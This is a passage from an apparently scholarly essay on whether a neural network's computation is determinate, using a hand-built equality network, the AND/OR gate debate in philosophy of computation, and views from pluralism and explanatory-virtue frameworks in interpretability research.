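- Incompatible descriptions of a network can meet our best criteria equally well. These criteria include interventional fit under simple mappings, economy and success on new inputs.
- Nothing further about the network favours one of these descriptions.
- If nothing about the network favours one description, no fact makes it right and the others wrong.
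- So there is no fact about which algorithm the network runs.

In the equality network with a copying layer, the next layer compares the objects within each pair, which favours the original algorithm over the crossed one. A cleaner example keeps the copying layer, L1 to L4, and the two kinds of object, but its next layer uses only the total of the four copies. The four units in that layer hold the total, the total minus 1, the total minus 2 and the total minus 3, with negative values replaced by zero. The output is the first unit, minus twice the second, plus twice the third, minus twice the fourth, which equals 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. As before, an output of 0 stands for the answer 1, so the network solves the equality task.

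Both algorithms pass all 256 swaps, the original when we map B1 to L1 and L2, and the crossed one when we map E1 to L1 and L3. The later layers don't distinguish between them either. Exchanging the second and third inputs leaves the total unchanged but turns each algorithm into the other. Anything about the network that favoured one would therefore favour the other equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model exchanges.

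*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats underdetermination, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, as a normal feature of inference from finite data. One of those explanations could still be the true one. To show that there is no single right description, the argument needs the stronger claim that no fact about the network determines which explanation is true. We can assess that claim because we know every weight.

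### AND or OR

Philosophers of computation have debated a simpler case. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
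| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the device is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Fresco and colleagues conclude that, for the gate on its own, there is no fact about which of the two functions it computes.

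Some devices compute the same function under either labelling. A gate that turns high into low and low into high, for example, computes NOT both ways. But only 256 of the 65,536 functions from four two-valued inputs to one two-valued output stay the same when we exchange 0 and 1 everywhere. The equality task is not one of them, because the exchange turns "the pairs agree" into "the pairs disagree".

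Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as 1, it is an AND gate. If we count medium and high as 1, it is an OR gate. This time we have changed which voltages we group together, as well as what we call them.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish these cases in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. In the gate with two ranges, only the interpretation of the groups of physical states changes, whereas in the gate with three ranges the groups themselves change. The distinction matters for networks because changing the groups, unlike changing their labels, may not be harmless.

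### Whether the descriptions really conflict

One could resist the argument by saying that the tied descriptions are the same description in different notation. This works for many cases like the gate with two ranges. For example, if we redefine B1 and B2 to be 1 when a pair differs instead of when it matches, the new version is equivalent to the original by Sun and Toneva's criterion, because any network that implements one also implements the other.

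The original and crossed algorithms are not equivalent by this criterion, since the first hand-built network implements only the original. But both can be true of the network that adds up its inputs. When we use either algorithm as a causal abstraction, we only predict what happens after certain interventions, and all those predictions are correct. The two descriptions conflict only if we also claim, for each algorithm, that the network performs its comparisons as separate steps. We can see from the later units that this claim is false for both, because the network adds up all four objects and checks whether the total is even, without ever comparing two of them.

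A third kind of object, coded 2, confirms this. As in the earlier network, the input 0, 0, 1, 2 refutes the crossed algorithm. But here the input 0, 1, 0, 2 also refutes the original algorithm, which predicts 1 although the network outputs 0. Both inputs total 3, so the description based on the total correctly predicts 0 for both.

This is a strong reply to the argument. The descriptions are compatible if they are about the effects of interventions, but if they are about steps, there is more to examine. The reply also covers networks with two independent pathways, whose full description includes both. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks both held in the same networks, although *Evaluating Explanations* cites them as mutually inconsistent explanations of one model.

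The reply is weaker for large networks because it requires us to know what counts as a step. Lorenz and Tull's stricter definition of abstraction requires a separate part of the network for each rule. When each unit helps carry many pieces of information, we have to decide what counts as a part before we can apply the definition.

### Content, training and mechanism

Shagrir accepts that a device can implement several functions at once, but he denies that it computes all of them in every context. Two gates with three voltage ranges can add two binary digits under one grouping of the voltages, while under another grouping they are a pair of OR gates. When someone uses the device for addition, we classify it as an adder, along with other adders that can't be described in a second way. The voltages can't explain this classification, since they support both descriptions, so Shagrir argues that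 content, meaning what the states stand for, must explain it. For example, if low and medium voltages stand for zero and high voltages stand for one, one of the gates computes AND.

For a neural network, content often settles what the inputs and outputs mean. When a language model produces the word "yes", nobody has to decide whether a high voltage means true. Content helps less with intermediate steps. On the view that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, what an internal state represents depends largely on its role in the algorithm. We would then need to know the algorithm to find the content that was supposed to identify it. Dewhurst (2016) warns of this circle in *Individuation Without Representation*. Shagrir's answer needs an account of content that doesn't rely on causal role alone.

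Training history might identify one right description. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold the intermediate values of one algorithm and not its rival's. Reversible maps made both algorithms fit, but it would be odd to say there was no fact about which one those networks had learned. Ordinary training, however, rewards only answers. With two kinds of object, the training examples are the same whether the trainer meant to teach sameness within pairs, the crossed comparison or evenness. The history of such a network can explain why it gives those answers without supporting any of the three algorithms over the others.

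Dewhurst appeals instead to the mechanism. He agrees that nothing in the gate makes it AND rather than OR, but he thinks its computation is still determinate, because the computation is the pattern of voltages itself. A mirror-image gate would give a low voltage only when both inputs are low. Either gate could serve as an AND gate in some system, but in a single system we could easily tell them apart by their voltages.

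This view makes computation objective, but it distinguishes computations very finely. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function. Shagrir adds that a device would count as a different computer if it distinguished one more range of voltages, even if nobody used the extra range. Dewhurst concedes that the view, taken to the extreme, may imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and he suggests that experts might have to say which physical differences matter. By his standard, two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights would run different computations. There would be a fact about what each network computes, but not the kind researchers want, since they ask about algorithms because different networks can share them.

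The appeal to mechanism is more useful when it includes the parts around the one in question. Fresco and colleagues take their example from a neurone that helps locusts escape approaching objects. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his collaborators studied how it combines an object's apparent size with its speed. One part of the cell adds the two signals. But the branches leading to that part compress their signals, one of them logarithmically, and the part that follows exponentiates the sum. Adding logarithms and exponentiating the result amounts to multiplying, so the neurone as a whole multiplies.

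According to Fresco and colleagues, the surrounding parts "tap off" multiplication. The place where the signals add is still indeterminate on its own, and different surroundings could use it for addition. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding parts may be indeterminate too. We might then learn what one part computes only relative to what its neighbours compute.

Researchers can do this more easily in an artificial network, where they can inspect every neighbour. The subtraction in H1 to H4 separates the original algorithm from the crossed one in this way. When the neighbours use only the total, the same method shows that neither algorithm is a series of steps in the network.

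### Rightness for a purpose

Pluralists accept that a network can have several right descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, citing the philosopher Angela Potochnik for the view that the appropriate kind of description depends on its purpose. Once researchers have specified the task, which explanation is best is an objective matter. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. Asking fewer questions can't break a tie between explanations that fit perfectly, because those explanations will still fit and others may too.

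This kind of pluralism still rules out a lot. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses to them. The paper reports a similar result from trying to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a language model. Predictions from every layer were much better than guessing, but none were significantly better than those from the layers of 100 copies with random weights. A method can therefore seem useful while measuring something that doesn't depend on training.

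A pragmatist can accept Richmond's account of computational explanation, which doesn't need a further fact about which computation a brain or network really performs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies a similar view to interpretability, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. On this view, scientists can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing what it says about hidden causes. The paper's example is a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can use the features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. But the contrast between what is observed and what is hidden is less clear in a network, because we can record every activation and the remaining dispute is about how to group them.

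Calling computation a useful fiction doesn't remove the problem either. Fresco and colleagues point out that someone who treats a brain circuit as an AND gate only for convenience still needs a reason to prefer AND to OR. They can appeal to the scientist's perspective, but then the answer may depend on us. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, notes that some philosophers who make this appeal end up with positions that seem not realist enough for Frances Egan, who wants to keep computation real while deflating talk of representation.

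Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid having to choose by allowing a network to implement several algorithms at once. The network that adds up its inputs implements both the original and the crossed algorithm, each under its own mapping, and a claim of implementation is as objective as any other claim about interventions. They leave further tests, such as prediction on new inputs, to settle which algorithm explains what we want to know. Shagrir also allows several implementations at once, but he reserves the word "computation" for the one that content selects. The drawback of allowing several implementations is that "the network implements this algorithm" is a weaker claim than most people would assume, because it doesn't rule out a rival algorithm.

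### Whether explanatory virtues are evidence of truth

When evidence leaves several theories standing, scientists often prefer the simplest or the most unified. *Evaluating Explanations* collects such preferences into an explanatory-virtues framework for interpretability, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to three virtues when choosing between explanations:

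- **Simplicity** can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they devised it.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if no small edit would improve its score, where the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the known data, minus its complexity.

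We can apply the last of these to a simple equality algorithm with one exception, such as a pair of objects that the network wrongly treats as the same. Suppose the simple algorithm allows for errors in 1% of runs, and we see one error. Adding the exception saves about 6.6 bits, because the error is no longer surprising. Naming one input takes 4 bits if there are sixteen inputs and about 20 bits if there are a million. So after a single error, the exception is worth adding in the small task but not in the large one.

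Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as reliable signs of truth, and refer readers elsewhere for most of the defence. The case for fruitfulness is good. An explanation that was only tailored to old data would have no special reason to fit new data, so fitting new data is evidence that an explanation has captured something about the network.

Simplicity is harder to defend. The three measures can rank explanations differently, and the paper calls the right measure an open question. Evidence that training tends to produce compact solutions is a reason to trust simplicity in networks, though not everywhere in science. But this evidence supports a simple description only if our measure matches what is simple for a network. Small transformers, for example, learn to add whole numbers by multiplying cosines, a method few people would use.

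Even a perfect measure would not decide every case. The original and crossed algorithms have the same number of variables and the same rules, and they are equally accurate on the network that adds up its inputs. Any measure that ignores the order of the inputs gives them the same score. Preferring the algorithm that compares neighbouring inputs would break the tie, but that preference would reflect how we wrote down the task.

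### Using a description to predict or change a network

These views lead to different precautions when someone relies on an interpretation.

| What settles the description | Before predicting behaviour | Before changing the network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own steps | Find inputs on which the candidates disagree, and test them | Locate the part that performs the step |
| Content | Check that inputs and outputs mean the same in the new setting | Check which value of a variable stands for what |
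| Physical mechanism | Repeat the tests on each new network | Specify the change in weights or activations |
| Surrounding parts | Check that the same later parts will use the variable | Look for other tasks that use it |
| The user's purpose | Compare the predictions of all tied descriptions | Test the intended effect, with a randomised network as a control |
| Explanatory virtues | Prefer descriptions that have predicted new data | Prefer an edit that needs no special exceptions |

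Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that a mapping is reliable only for the interventions it covers, so someone who trains the network further should test the mapping again.

Sources disagree about whether an investigation should end when explanations are tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations. Fresco and colleagues consider the corresponding answer for a neurone, that it computes either AND or OR, but object that accepting this answer would end the investigation too early.

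Both algorithms can be right, depending on what the network will have to do. If the network that adds up its inputs will only receive two kinds of object, both correctly predict the effect of setting any of L1 to L4 to 0 or 1, and a researcher who wants to control its answers does not need to look further. If a third kind might appear, each algorithm will sometimes predict wrongly, and the researcher has reason to look for the total.
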